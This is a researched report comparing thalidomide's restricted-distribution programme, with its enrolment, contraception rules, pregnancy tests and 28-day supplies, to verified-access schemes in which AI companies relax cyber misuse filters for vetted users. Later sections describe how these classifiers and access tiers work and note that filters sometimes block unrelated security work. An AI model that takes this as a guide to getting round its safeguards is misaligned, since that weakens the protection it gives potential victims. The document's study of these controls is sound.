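# Thalidomide's return under restricted distribution and gated access to dangerous AI capabilities

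## Thalidomide's withdrawal and return

Thalidomide is a sedative that went on sale in the late 1950s and proved to be a teratogen, a substance that causes birth defects when it reaches a fetus. It injured more than 10,000 children before its makers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had kept it off the American market, approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, on condition that every doctor, pharmacy and patient enrol in a safety programme run by the manufacturer and meet set conditions. This arrangement is called restricted distribution. Similar schemes have covered isotretinoin, an acne drug that is also a teratogen, and clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells. Since 2026, AI companies have offered some of their models' most dangerous capabilities only to verified users.

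### A sedative sold as harmless

The German company Chemie Grünenthal patented thalidomide in 1954 but took three years to find a use for it. The New York Review of Books recounted in 2001 that the company's chemists had found the compound by chance while looking for new antibiotics. It did not kill bacteria, but laboratory animals survived every dose. The company tried it without success on constipation, seizures and influenza before noticing that it calmed people. Doctors were worried about the dangers of barbiturates, the usual sedatives, so a pill that seemed impossible to overdose on was appealing. Distillers, the British licensee, ran no further human trials and advertised the drug in *The Lancet* as "outstandingly safe", beside a picture of a child playing with open medicine bottles. Firms sold it in 46 countries, usually without prescription.

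Thalidomide also suppressed nausea, and doctors began giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Some handed out free sample packets, which is one reason nobody will ever know how many women took it (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Vargesson estimates that over 10,000 children were born with severe defects, and other estimates run to 12,000. These figures exclude miscarriages and stillbirths. The best-known injury is phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing and the hand or foot grows close to the trunk. The drug also damaged eyes, ears, hearts, kidneys and intestines, and as many as 40% of severely affected babies died in infancy.

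All this harm came from exposure between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation, and the type of injury depended on the date. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, a 2020 review, links exposure in the earliest days to missing external ears, after day 24 to damaged arms and after day 27 to damaged legs. A single 50 mg tablet was enough to cause injury. The window opens on day 34 counted from the last menstrual period, less than a week after a woman with a regular cycle would notice that she was late, so many women must have taken the drug before they knew they were pregnant.

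The first warning about thalidomide was nerve damage in adults. In late 1960 a British doctor described four patients with nerve and muscle disorders, a reaction that Distillers called rare. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, publicly linked the drug to malformations, and the following month the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported severe abnormalities in about a fifth of the pregnancies he had seen in women taking it. Grünenthal in Germany and Distillers in Britain withdrew the drug within days of each other, and most of the world followed by 1962. Belated experiments produced deformities in rabbits, chickens and monkeys. Neither Grünenthal nor anyone who worked there was ever convicted over the drug.

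### The American refusal

Grünenthal's American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The application went to Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. The law required a manufacturer to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Kelsey judged the evidence inadequate and held to that under constant pressure from the company, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Vargesson reports that she was worried about the cases of nerve damage and about what the drug might do during pregnancy. Richardson-Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962.

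WETA counts 17 American cases of birth defects, against more than 2,500 in Germany. The refusal kept thalidomide off the market, but about 20,000 Americans had taken it by 1962 in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls an unregulated clinical trial. The near miss helped the Kefauver-Harris Amendments pass Congress that year. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and thalidomide would have to meet that higher standard to return.

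### Six patients in Jerusalem

Thalidomide returned to use as a treatment for erythema nodosum leprosum (ENL), an inflammatory reaction that causes painful skin lesions and fever in some people with leprosy. Time reported that the dermatologists Felix Sagher and Jacob Sheskin had a 44-year-old patient who had spent 19 months in a Jerusalem hospital with pain, fever and insomnia. They gave him and five others thalidomide as a sedative. The skin lesions began to clear within two days, according to *A review of thalidomide's history and current dermatological applications*.

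Sheskin (1965) reported the six consecutive cases, all of which had resolved quickly, and explained that he was publishing early because others needed to check the finding. Six patients with no comparison group were weak evidence, but controlled trials followed. By 1975 the US Public Health Service was supplying the drug to Americans with ENL under a "compassionate use" programme, which lets patients have an unapproved drug when they lack good alternatives.

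That programme also placed severe restrictions on access. Leo Yoder, who had prescribed thalidomide for more than 20 years at the national leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, described it at a public workshop that three federal health agencies held in September 1997. A woman who could become pregnant had to either be sterilised or stay in the hospital for as long as she took the drug. Yoder knew of no birth defects from ENL treatment in the United States, though some had occurred in countries with looser controls. NIH's *Thalidomide* (1997), the workshop summary, also records that Cynthia Pearson of the National Women's Health Network replied that the condition was unacceptable. If the condition was workable at all, it was because ENL is so rare in the United States, where doctors diagnose no more than a hundred new cases a year.

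### Buyers' clubs and the case for a legal supply

The AIDS epidemic greatly increased demand for thalidomide. In 1991 Gilla Kaplan of Rockefeller University found that the drug suppresses tumour necrosis factor alpha, a protein that drives inflammation, and researchers began to test it against the wasting and severe mouth ulcers of late AIDS. Patients with months to live did not wait for the results and turned to buyers' clubs, groups that obtained unapproved medicines for their members. The clubs bought thalidomide in Brazil and distributed it in New York and San Francisco. *Thalidomide Gets Strict FDA Approval* (San Jose Mercury News, 1998) reports that this trade prompted the FDA to consider approving the drug.

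The agency took legal action against the clubs. It also opened legal routes to the drug. In 1995 it invited manufacturers to apply for approval. BioCentury's *Synovir thalidomide* (1995) reported that in September of that year the agency authorised compassionate use for AIDS patients with wasting. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, explained the reasoning at the 1997 workshop. She said that severe restrictions on a drug people badly want may lead to its wider use under uncontrolled conditions, through clubs and the sharing of pills. Nancy Paller described such a case. Her son, who had HIV, first took thalidomide smuggled in from Brazil and only later got it legally, through a single-patient permit.

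Randolph Warren's support was more surprising. He was born with malformed limbs after his mother took thalidomide, and he led the Thalidomide Victims' Association of Canada, which feared unregulated access even more than regulated sale. Warren accepted the drug's return as a temporary measure while chemists looked for a safer related drug. He wanted doctors and pharmacists to be certified, the word "thalidomide" to appear beside any brand name, and someone to be accountable for new victims. James Allen of the American Medical Association, speaking for himself, warned that doctors would get around the system if the paperwork grew too heavy.

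It is hard to say how much weight this argument deserves. The clubs existed, but the workshop summary doesn't estimate how many people bought from them, or how many of those were women who might become pregnant. Woodcock's claim was a forecast of how people would behave, supported by a few known cases. It was probably persuasive because there was no better option. The Carville rules could not have worked for thousands of AIDS patients living at home, and people were already getting around the ban.

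Early pregnancy testing also helped. Christine Mauck, an FDA physician, told the workshop that a test can detect pregnancy about ten days after conception, early enough for a woman to stop the drug before the sensitive period begins. She did not think this would prevent every exposure.

### The 1998 approval

Celgene, a small New Jersey company that had never brought a drug to market, submitted the successful application. An FDA advisory committee backed it in September 1997, and the agency and the company then spent ten months working out how to distribute the drug. The FDA approved thalidomide on 16 July 1998 for the skin lesions of ENL. FDA (1998) announced that in double-blind controlled trials the lesions had improved in at least 70–80% of patients on thalidomide, compared with about 25% on placebo. The agency also relied on more than 30 years of published reports and Public Health Service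 experience. Some of the trials were over 25 years old, but so large a difference is hard to attribute to chance or to the natural course of the disease.

Under the new conditions, Celgene had to run a restricted-distribution programme called the System for Thalidomide Education and Prescribing Safety (STEPS). It tied each prescription to registration, contraception and, for women who could become pregnant, regular pregnancy tests. Celgene's stated goal was no birth defects. Norman Fost, a paediatrician and ethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told the *Mercury News* that this was "certainly not achievable" and that the sensible question was how close reasonable measures could come to it. Warren, whose group had helped to design the rules, expected the drug to cause birth defects again.

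Everyone involved also knew that leprosy was only the formal purpose of the approval. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA has not approved it for (off-label prescribing), and the newspaper expected most thalidomide prescriptions to be off-label, chiefly for AIDS. Approving the drug for a hundred new leprosy patients a year therefore opened it to a much larger population, and the safety programme had to be designed for that population.

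Zeldis, Williams and colleagues (1999) presented STEPS as a possible model for other drugs with large benefits and grave risks. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), for a particular drug. Thalidomide's programme now operates as a REMS.

### Cancer becomes the main use

The forecast about AIDS was wrong, or at least short-lived. Thalidomide's main use became treating multiple myeloma, an incurable cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. Tumours need new blood vessels, thalidomide can stop those vessels growing, and myeloma patients with many vessels in their marrow tend to do badly. Doctors at the University of Arkansas therefore gave the drug to five patients with end-stage disease. One of them, for whom two rounds of high-dose chemotherapy had already failed, went into nearly complete remission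 within three months.

*Antitumor Activity of Thalidomide in Refractory Multiple Myeloma* (Singhal et al., 1999) describes the trial that followed, which enrolled 84 patients at that one centre between December 1997 and June 1998. All had disease that was progressing despite earlier treatment, and 76 had relapsed after high-dose chemotherapy. They started on 200 mg a night, and the dose rose by 200 mg every two weeks to 800 mg if they could tolerate it. Success meant a lasting fall in paraprotein, the abnormal protein that myeloma cells release into blood and urine. It fell by at least a quarter in 27 patients (32%).

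The trial had no control group, and counting a fall in paraprotein of a quarter as a response was lenient. Paraprotein fell by at least half in 21 patients (25%). Celgene supplied the capsules, and one co-author, Jerome Zeldis, was the company's chief medical officer by 2001. The results also gave little support to the theory behind the trial, since the density of blood vessels in the marrow did not change significantly in the patients who responded. Still, these patients had few options left, and paraprotein fell by 90% in eight of them, which does not usually happen without treatment. Later work supported the trial's response rate. *The current status of thalidomide in the management of multiple myeloma* (2005) gives a consistent rate of about 30% across studies of relapsed and resistant disease.

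Oncologists prescribed thalidomide widely before the FDA approved it for any cancer. The same review estimates that more than 50,000 myeloma patients had taken the drug by 2005, and at about that time the trade magazine Baseline reported that over 90% of prescriptions were going to cancer patients, still an unapproved use. Celgene had predicted fewer than 10,000 users in the first year, and by 2006 the total since launch had passed 130,000. The company promoted unapproved uses, but much of this demand would have arisen anyway because patients lacked good alternatives.

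In May 2006, the FDA granted accelerated approval to thalidomide with the steroid dexamethasone for newly diagnosed myeloma. Accelerated approval rests on an early sign of benefit, before anyone has shown that patients live longer or feel better. Celgene acknowledged in *Thalomid(R) sNDA Granted FDA Approval For Treatment Of Newly Diagnosed Multiple Myeloma* (2006) that no controlled trial had yet shown either. The main evidence was a trial in more than 200 untreated patients. BioWorld reported that it compared the combination with dexamethasone alone, and CancerNetwork noted that it was open-label, meaning that patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. HealthDay reported that two studies from earlier that year had produced conflicting results on survival.

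Using thalidomide to treat cancer also brought a risk of blood clots. In one controlled trial, 22.5% of patients taking it with dexamethasone developed clots in the veins or lungs, compared with 4.9% of those taking dexamethasone alone. STEPS existed to prevent birth defects and had no check for clots.

### The question for AI

Gated access means offering an AI capability only to users who have passed a check of identity, purpose or both. The capabilities at issue are mainly finding and exploiting software flaws, and helping with biological work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Both are dual use, meaning they can serve protective or harmful purposes. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and a vaccine researcher needs some of the same knowledge as someone building a weapon. A company that refuses everybody fails the defenders and may send them to models with open weights,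 which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. This resembles Woodcock's worry about the buyers' clubs, but the comparison is an inference, because the thalidomide sources do not discuss AI and little published work compares the two kinds of gate directly. Thalidomide's gate had a short list of people to enrol, a physical capsule to count and a test that could show in time whether harm was about to happen. It is not yet clear which of these has an equivalent when the product is a model's answer.

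## How the thalidomide programme controlled each prescription

Under STEPS, the doctor, patient and pharmacist each had to meet conditions before the patient could receive thalidomide, and had to meet most of them again every four weeks. Celgene kept the registry that connected them. A late-2003 version of the drug's label, *THALOMID (thalidomide) Capsules*, sets out the whole procedure. The rules in force in 2026 are much the same, although a woman who could become pregnant now needs two negative pregnancy tests before treatment instead of the one that STEPS required.

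### Earlier schemes and a limited launch

Zeldis and colleagues wrote that STEPS drew on experience with isotretinoin and clozapine. The American isotretinoin programme of the time relied mainly on persuasion. Doctors received warnings, consent forms and contraceptive advice to pass on, and women could choose to join a follow-up survey. Clozapine was controlled more strictly, with pharmacists releasing the next supply only after a blood test showed that the patient still had enough white cells. STEPS combined isotretinoin's contraceptive counselling with clozapine's rule that patients got no drug without a test result.

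Celgene also promised to change the programme if surveys or reported pregnancies showed it was failing, and it revised STEPS in 2001. Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid Initial Availability Will Be Limited to 500 Physicians* reported that only 500 physicians and 500 pharmacies would have access to the drug in the first three months. Although the cap did not keep numbers low for long, such a limit lets a company find faults in its procedures while few patients are at risk.

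### Enrolment, consent and contraception

In 2003, a doctor prescribing thalidomide to a 35-year-old woman with myeloma had to be on Celgene's prescriber registry, which required agreeing to the programme's rules on eligibility and monitoring. The doctor then had to judge whether she qualified. A woman who could become pregnant was eligible only if other treatments were inappropriate and she could understand and reliably follow instructions. Celgene counted every sexually mature woman as able to become pregnant unless she had had a hysterectomy or her last period was at least 24 months earlier, even if she was infertile for another reason.

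The doctor then counselled her, warning her in person and in writing about what the drug could do to a fetus and that contraception can fail. She read a brochure or watched a videotape. Someone read the consent form aloud in the language of her choice, and she signed it, accepting that she would get no thalidomide if she did not follow her doctor's instructions. The doctor also signed, to confirm having explained the risks and answered her questions. For patients aged 12 to 18, a parent or guardian had to promise to make sure the patient complied.

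A woman who could become pregnant had to use two methods of contraception at once for four weeks before the first dose, throughout treatment and for four weeks after the last dose. At least one had to be highly effective, such as an intrauterine device, hormonal contraception, sterilisation or a partner's vasectomy. The other could be a latex condom, a diaphragm or a cervical cap. The only alternative was to abstain continuously from sex with men. Some HIV drugs, certain antibiotics and St John's wort can weaken hormonal contraception, so women taking them had to choose two other methods.

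The contraception requirement is meant to protect a possible fetus, but it can add to the patient's own medical risks. Thalidomide, cancer and contraceptives containing oestrogen can each make blood clots more likely, and nobody knows whether the risks add together. An intrauterine device or an implant may cause infection or bleeding if the patient's blood counts have fallen. Guideline Central's *Thalidomide (Thalomid) Drug Information*, which reproduces the current label, lists these problems among the things to consider when choosing a method. The programme leaves it to the patient and her doctor to find a combination she can tolerate.

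### The timing of the pregnancy tests

Under the 2003 label, the woman took a pregnancy test within the 24 hours before starting treatment, and the doctor could not issue a prescription without a written report of a negative result. She then took a test weekly for four weeks, and after that every four weeks if her periods were regular or every two weeks if they were not.

The weekly tests can catch a pregnancy that the first test misses. A test detects pregnancy only from about ten days after conception, so a woman tested on day 9 could pass and start treatment. Her next weekly test would fall on day 16, before the drug starts to do damage at about day 20. Thalidomide leaves the body quickly, with a half-life of roughly five to seven hours, so stopping on day 16 should end the exposure in time.

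With testing every four weeks, a woman who tests negative on day 9 after conception is not tested again until day 37, when the sensitive period is already over. From the second month onwards, the programme therefore relies on contraception and on the woman noticing that her menstrual period is late. In a regular cycle, she can notice this about two weeks after conception, and she must then stop the drug at once and call her doctor. Women with irregular cycles lack this signal, which is presumably why they have to test every two weeks. Even then, a pregnancy could go undetected until day 23, a few days into the sensitive period.

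The current label requires two negative pregnancy tests before the first prescription, one 10 to 14 days beforehand and one within 24 hours. The added earlier test probably helps mainly by guarding against a mistaken result, because any pregnancy it could detect should still show up the day before treatment. It cannot detect a conception in the last few days before treatment, so the weekly tests remain the safeguard for those cases.

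### Authorisation and the 28-day supply

The woman also had to answer a confidential survey about her contraception, her tests and her use of the drug. By 2013 she had to answer it by telephone every month before her doctor could write a prescription, according to a Celgene protocol that the FDA (2013) posted. NCODA (2026), an association for oncology pharmacy, explains that prescribers complete their own monthly survey to obtain an authorisation number, which then goes to a certified specialty pharmacy.

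In 2003 the pharmacist, who also had to be registered, telephoned Celgene to activate the authorisation number. Celgene gave a confirmation number, which the pharmacist wrote on the prescription before dispensing the drug. The call let the company check each sale before it happened, whereas an ordinary prescription leaves the decision to dispense to the doctor and the pharmacist.

The pharmacist had to observe several other limits:

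- The prescription could be no more than seven days old, and the doctor could not telephone it in.
- The supply could not exceed 28 days, and there were no refills, so each month needed a new prescription and a new authorisation.
- The patient could collect the next supply only when fewer than seven days' worth remained from the last.
- The capsules had to stay in their original blister packs, and each one carried a "Do Not Get Pregnant" symbol.

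Together these limits meant that a patient who followed the rules never had more than about five weeks' supply at home. That restricted how much she could pass on to someone else and how long she could keep taking the drug without another pregnancy test. Under the later *THALOMID (thalidomide) Patient-Physician Agreement Form* (Celgene, 2013), a woman agrees to take a new test if the pharmacy has not dispensed the drug within seven days of the last one. She also agrees to return unused capsules, for which Celgene pays the postage but gives no refund. The Lenalidomide REMS, which covers a close relative of thalidomide that treats the same cancer, requires pharmacies to keep a running inventory of each strength and get permission before transferring any to another pharmacy.

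The pregnancy test was the only condition on the woman herself that involved a measurement. Celgene relied on her and her doctor to report her contraception and had no way to see whether she used it.

### What happens after a pregnancy

If a woman became pregnant while taking thalidomide, she had to stop the drug immediately and see an obstetrician experienced in reproductive toxicity. Her doctor had to report any suspected fetal exposure to the FDA and Celgene.

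Under the 2013 protocol, Celgene had to notify the FDA of each pregnancy within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 15 days. Its safety staff wrote to the doctors involved every trimester until they knew the outcome, and then every three months until the baby was a year old. To find out why the pregnancy had happened, they also asked the patient which contraceptives she had used, whether she had had unprotected sex and why, and whether she had read and understood the warnings.

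Celgene used its control of authorisations to get answers from prescribers. If a prescriber ignored two letters and a telephone call, staff flagged the name, and the prescriber's next request for an authorisation went to a safety specialist, who was to remind the prescriber to fill in the form. The sanction was mild, because the protocol does not tell staff to refuse the authorisation.

### Men, and women who cannot become pregnant

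Men must also register, sign an agreement and answer the survey. Thalidomide passes into semen, so they must use a condom during any sexual contact with a woman who could become pregnant, even after a vasectomy. The current rules also require condoms during breaks in treatment and for four weeks after it ends. Men may not donate sperm, and no patient may donate blood. These rules are precautions, since swallowing the drug is the only kind of exposure known to have caused birth defects, and the 2003 label described the risk from semen as unknown.

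A woman who cannot become pregnant certifies that she has had a hysterectomy or is at least two years past menopause. She does not need contraception or pregnancy tests, and under the current rules she is exempt from the monthly survey. She still signs an agreement, uses a certified pharmacy and receives 28 days' supply at a time, because her capsules could harm the fetus if a pregnant woman took them.

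The programme could sort people this way because the main risk depended on a biological fact that a doctor could establish beforehand. About one patient in twenty then faced the strictest checks. AI companies have a harder task because the danger from a user depends largely on intentions, which no laboratory test can measure. This comparison is also an inference.

### How many pregnancies the programme recorded

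*Thalidomide use in the US* (Uhl et al., 2006) reviewed the records of everyone who registered with STEPS between September 1998 and the end of 2004. Of about 124,000 patients, 43% were female, but only about 6,000 could become pregnant. Of these women, 72 had a positive pregnancy test, and 69 of those results were false.

Three women were actually pregnant. One had tested negative before receiving thalidomide. She stopped the drug when she later tested positive, and the pregnancy ended in miscarriage. The other two turned out to have been pregnant before they received the drug. The review therefore found one pregnancy during treatment among roughly 6,000 women, and no child born with thalidomide injuries.

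False positive pregnancy tests outnumbered real pregnancies by 23 to 1. Even an accurate test produces some errors, and these can be expected to outnumber real cases when thousands of women are tested repeatedly for something very rare. The drug or the disease may also contribute. Pregnancy tests detect the hormone human chorionic gonadotropin, and *Post-marketing safety of immunomodulatory drugs in multiple myeloma* identifies 34 reports of raised levels among about 21,000 adverse-event reports on thalidomide that reached the FDA. Such reports were over 100 times as common for thalidomide as for other drugs in the database, but the comparison is unfair because few other drugs require women to have the hormone measured every month. Each false result could interrupt treatment for a serious illness.

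The Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* describes two patient surveys in which women who could become pregnant reported no pregnancies. The first ran from October 1998 to July 2001 and was mandatory for every patient. It included 26,655 people, 6% of whom were women who could become pregnant. The second ran from 2001 to 2004 and was voluntary. It enrolled 34,815 people, about 47% of those the researchers contacted, and only 3% were women who could become pregnant.

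The surveys' zeros are not conclusive. Six per cent of the first survey is about 1,600 women, and by a standard statistical rule, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 530 even if no cases are found among 1,600 people. In the voluntary survey, women who were careless about contraception may also have been less willing to answer questions about it. The surveys covered much the same patients in the same years as the review by Uhl and colleagues, so they do not count as independent confirmation. That review found three pregnancies where the surveys had found none, so the surveys must have been incomplete.

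Neither kind of study was designed to count pregnancies among the partners of male patients. Two such pregnancies occurred in the first year after launch. According to Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid*, the couples conceived 35 and 65 days after the man stopped treatment, and Celgene maintained that neither case broke the rules, which required contraception for one month after treatment. The drug leaves the body quickly, so neither fetus is likely to have been exposed to it.

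A programme can look better or worse depending on whether its managers count exposed pregnancies or affected births. A fetus exposed to the drug outside the sensitive period may escape injury. If a pregnancy ends in miscarriage or abortion after exposure, no injured child is born, but the programme has still failed to prevent the exposure. The miscarriage that Uhl and colleagues recorded may have been caused by thalidomide, which can kill a fetus, or it may have been one of the many that happen without any drug. Celgene's registry protocol listed live births, miscarriages, abortions and stillbirths separately, along with pregnancies whose outcome was pending and those that staff had lost track of. Exposures are the better measure of the checks, because the checks are meant to prevent them.

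### What the counts cannot prove

Uhl and colleagues concluded that STEPS was critical to managing the risk. Their data are good evidence that recorded exposures were very rare, but they can't show how much of that was due to the programme. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with similar women who took thalidomide with only a printed warning. No such group existed in the United States, and creating one would have been unethical given the drug's history.

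There are other reasons to expect few pregnancies. Most patients had cancer, and women being treated for cancer are often too ill to want a pregnancy, or less fertile because of earlier chemotherapy. Many of the 6,000 may have taken the drug for only a short time. Nearly all of them would have heard of thalidomide and the birth defects it caused. The figures don't show whether a simple warning would have prevented most of the pregnancies that STEPS prevented or only a few.

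The records also cover only people who registered. A pregnancy would enter the data only if someone reported it, so the records could miss a pregnant friend who took a patient's capsules, or a registered woman who lost a pregnancy early or concealed it. Comparison with other countries is difficult because, as Celgene noted, legal restrictions could prevent it from running such a closed system abroad, which would leave it without accurate figures on who took the drug. Exposures still happen elsewhere, and *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* counts five new cases of use during pregnancy there between 2015 and 2018.

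### The programme as a REMS

Under the 2007 law STEPS became the Thalomid REMS, after the drug's brand name. By June 2013 the enrolment forms described the programme as "formerly known as" STEPS. A doctor or patient would have noticed little difference. Prescribers and pharmacies must still obtain certification, patients must still sign an agreement, and pharmacies may supply the drug only to patients with an authorisation. The FDA calls these binding conditions "elements to assure safe use" and reserves them for drugs with the most serious risks.

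Lenalidomide and pomalidomide, both derived from thalidomide, now have similar REMS programmes of their own. In April 2026 the FDA approved changes to the lenalidomide programme that gave pharmacies the same training for all three drugs and clarified the audit requirements. The pomalidomide programme, which the FDA first approved in its shared form in February 2025, underwent similar changes. Iberdomide, a newer relative approved in August 2026, also has restricted distribution, according to Consultant360's *FDA Approval* (2026). *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* found that 11 of 62 REMS programmes were meant to prevent birth defects.

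Generic thalidomide has a separate programme, the Thalidomide REMS. In April 2023 the FDA approved one strength of a generic made by the Indian company Natco Pharma, and it approved the other three on 24 April 2026. Natco must have its REMS fully working before it ships any capsules, and the programme must be open to other generic manufacturers.

The 2023 approval letter also lists what the generic programme must report to the FDA every year, which indicates the failures the agency expects. The report must count prescriptions from uncertified doctors, supplies of more than 28 days, and sales by uncertified pharmacies, to patients who were not enrolled or without a confirmation number. It must give the results of audits and the number of doctors and pharmacies that lost their certification, with reasons. For each pregnancy it must record the patient's age, her contraception, the outcome and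 the cause. These requirements are more demanding than the early surveys because they cover the conduct of doctors and pharmacies as well as what patients report about themselves.

A manufacturer still collects the data, and outsiders may see little of it. The public copy of the April 2026 letter lists the assessment plan as an enclosure, but the FDA withheld the six pages that follow as confidential commercial information. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* counts 51 drugs or drug classes whose REMS programmes had elements to assure safe use in January 2021, and concludes that little is known about how far these elements make drug use safer. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department questioned whether the FDA had enough evidence to tell if the REMS system was meeting its goals.

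Insurance claims provide a partial check independent of the manufacturers. Three American databases, together covering 2000 to 2020, include 1,920 women who could become pregnant and started thalidomide, lenalidomide or pomalidomide. Only 12% had claims for two pregnancy tests before treatment. Of those who received a further supply, 52% had a claim for a test in the week before the pharmacy dispensed it.

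These figures do not prove that doctors skipped the tests. A clinic may run a cheap urine test without billing for it, and the databases include years when thalidomide's label specified only one test before treatment. But the gap is large, and the small number of recorded pregnancies does not explain it, since women who were using contraception or too ill to conceive would have had few pregnancies whether or not anyone tested them. Finding out how often the tests took place would require matching the programmes' records to the claims for the same women.

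## How AI companies verify users and unlock restricted capabilities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, each run a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. These programmes reduce refusals or unlock special models for approved users. A security worker starts with a general model that blocks most risky requests. For more access, she must apply, prove her identity, describe her work and get approval for a particular tier. Someone at her organisation then has to switch on the extra access, and the AI company normally records what she does with it. Thalidomide patients went through similar steps, but Celgene repeated its main checks for every 28-day supply, whereas the AI companies do most of their checking of people before the first use.

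### The general model and its filters

In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic explained that its generally available models block most cyber work because it is dual use. A misuse classifier does this by automatically reading requests and answers and stopping those it flags as dangerous.

The public product and the restricted one can be the same model. In June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that diverted questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic limited Mythos 5, which lacked some of those filters, to selected organisations. Approval for Mythos 5 therefore changes which filters a customer's requests pass through.

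Users may run into a filter during ordinary work. Sebastian van de Meer, a German blogger on IT security, was using Anthropic's coding tool in September 2026 when Opus 5.5 broke off an answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The notice listed the category as "cyber" and included a warning that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. He went through Anthropic's verification the same day. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), he explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so something other than the user's latest message can trigger a block.

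This kind of filter sits outside the model. Developers also train the model itself to refuse, and removing the filter doesn't undo that training. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes both kinds of block and the problem they share. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a developer who wants to fix it or from someone planning an attack. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the companies also ask who is making the request.

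### From chosen partners to an application form

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 as a pilot, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who verified their identity faced fewer blocks on security work. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in a separate, invitation-only scheme.

Anthropic started with a smaller group. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to organisations responsible for widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model.

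OpenAI took a different view of how to choose users. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published the same month, argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred objective criteria such as know-your-customer checks, a banking practice of verifying who customers are and what they do, and planned to automate the decisions over time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. But at first it gave access to its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, a selection process much like Anthropic's.

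Glasswing grew in June by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice of partners. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company also expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. Access also came to depend on the US government, which cleared Anthropic in late June to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026).

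In August Anthropic let more business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers couldn't type instructions to the model, so they couldn't ask it for an attack. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model. The thalidomide programme has no equivalent arrangement, because a patient cannot benefit from the drug without taking it.

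On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted security teams reduced filtering on its less powerful models, forming the current Cyber Verification Program. Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). This is strong evidence that approved users put the access to defensive use, but it doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, since a flaw stays open until someone writes and installs a fix.

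### A power company applies to Anthropic

A hypothetical power company wants to use Claude for three jobs. Its security staff need to analyse malicious software found on office computers. Its red team, employees who have permission to attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, wants help writing exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to break into a system. A few members of that team also want to test the systems that control the grid. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* places each job in a different tier.

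| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
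| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand | None |

All three tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber filters. An owner or administrator of the applicant company's account must submit its single application. That person needs a government photo ID and a phone camera, since Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. The applicant company supplies its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work and accepts the terms.

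Defense Access requires little more. The company must attest that its staff use multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at login, and that it replaces its API keys, the passwords software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. Independent researchers can also get Defense Access by providing a photo ID and a description of the work.

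Red Team Access requires much more evidence. The power company must show that it has a serious security programme, using the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current certificate under a recognised standard, or a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least a year. As a critical infrastructure operator, it can instead cite a security obligation in its sector, and it must provide its listing in the sector's registry. It must also name the testing team and its leader, give the approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs one proof of skill, such as testers with recognised certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test.

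Commercial testing firms follow another route. An established firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as an accreditation or recent credit for a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such an item needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past 12 months. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough.

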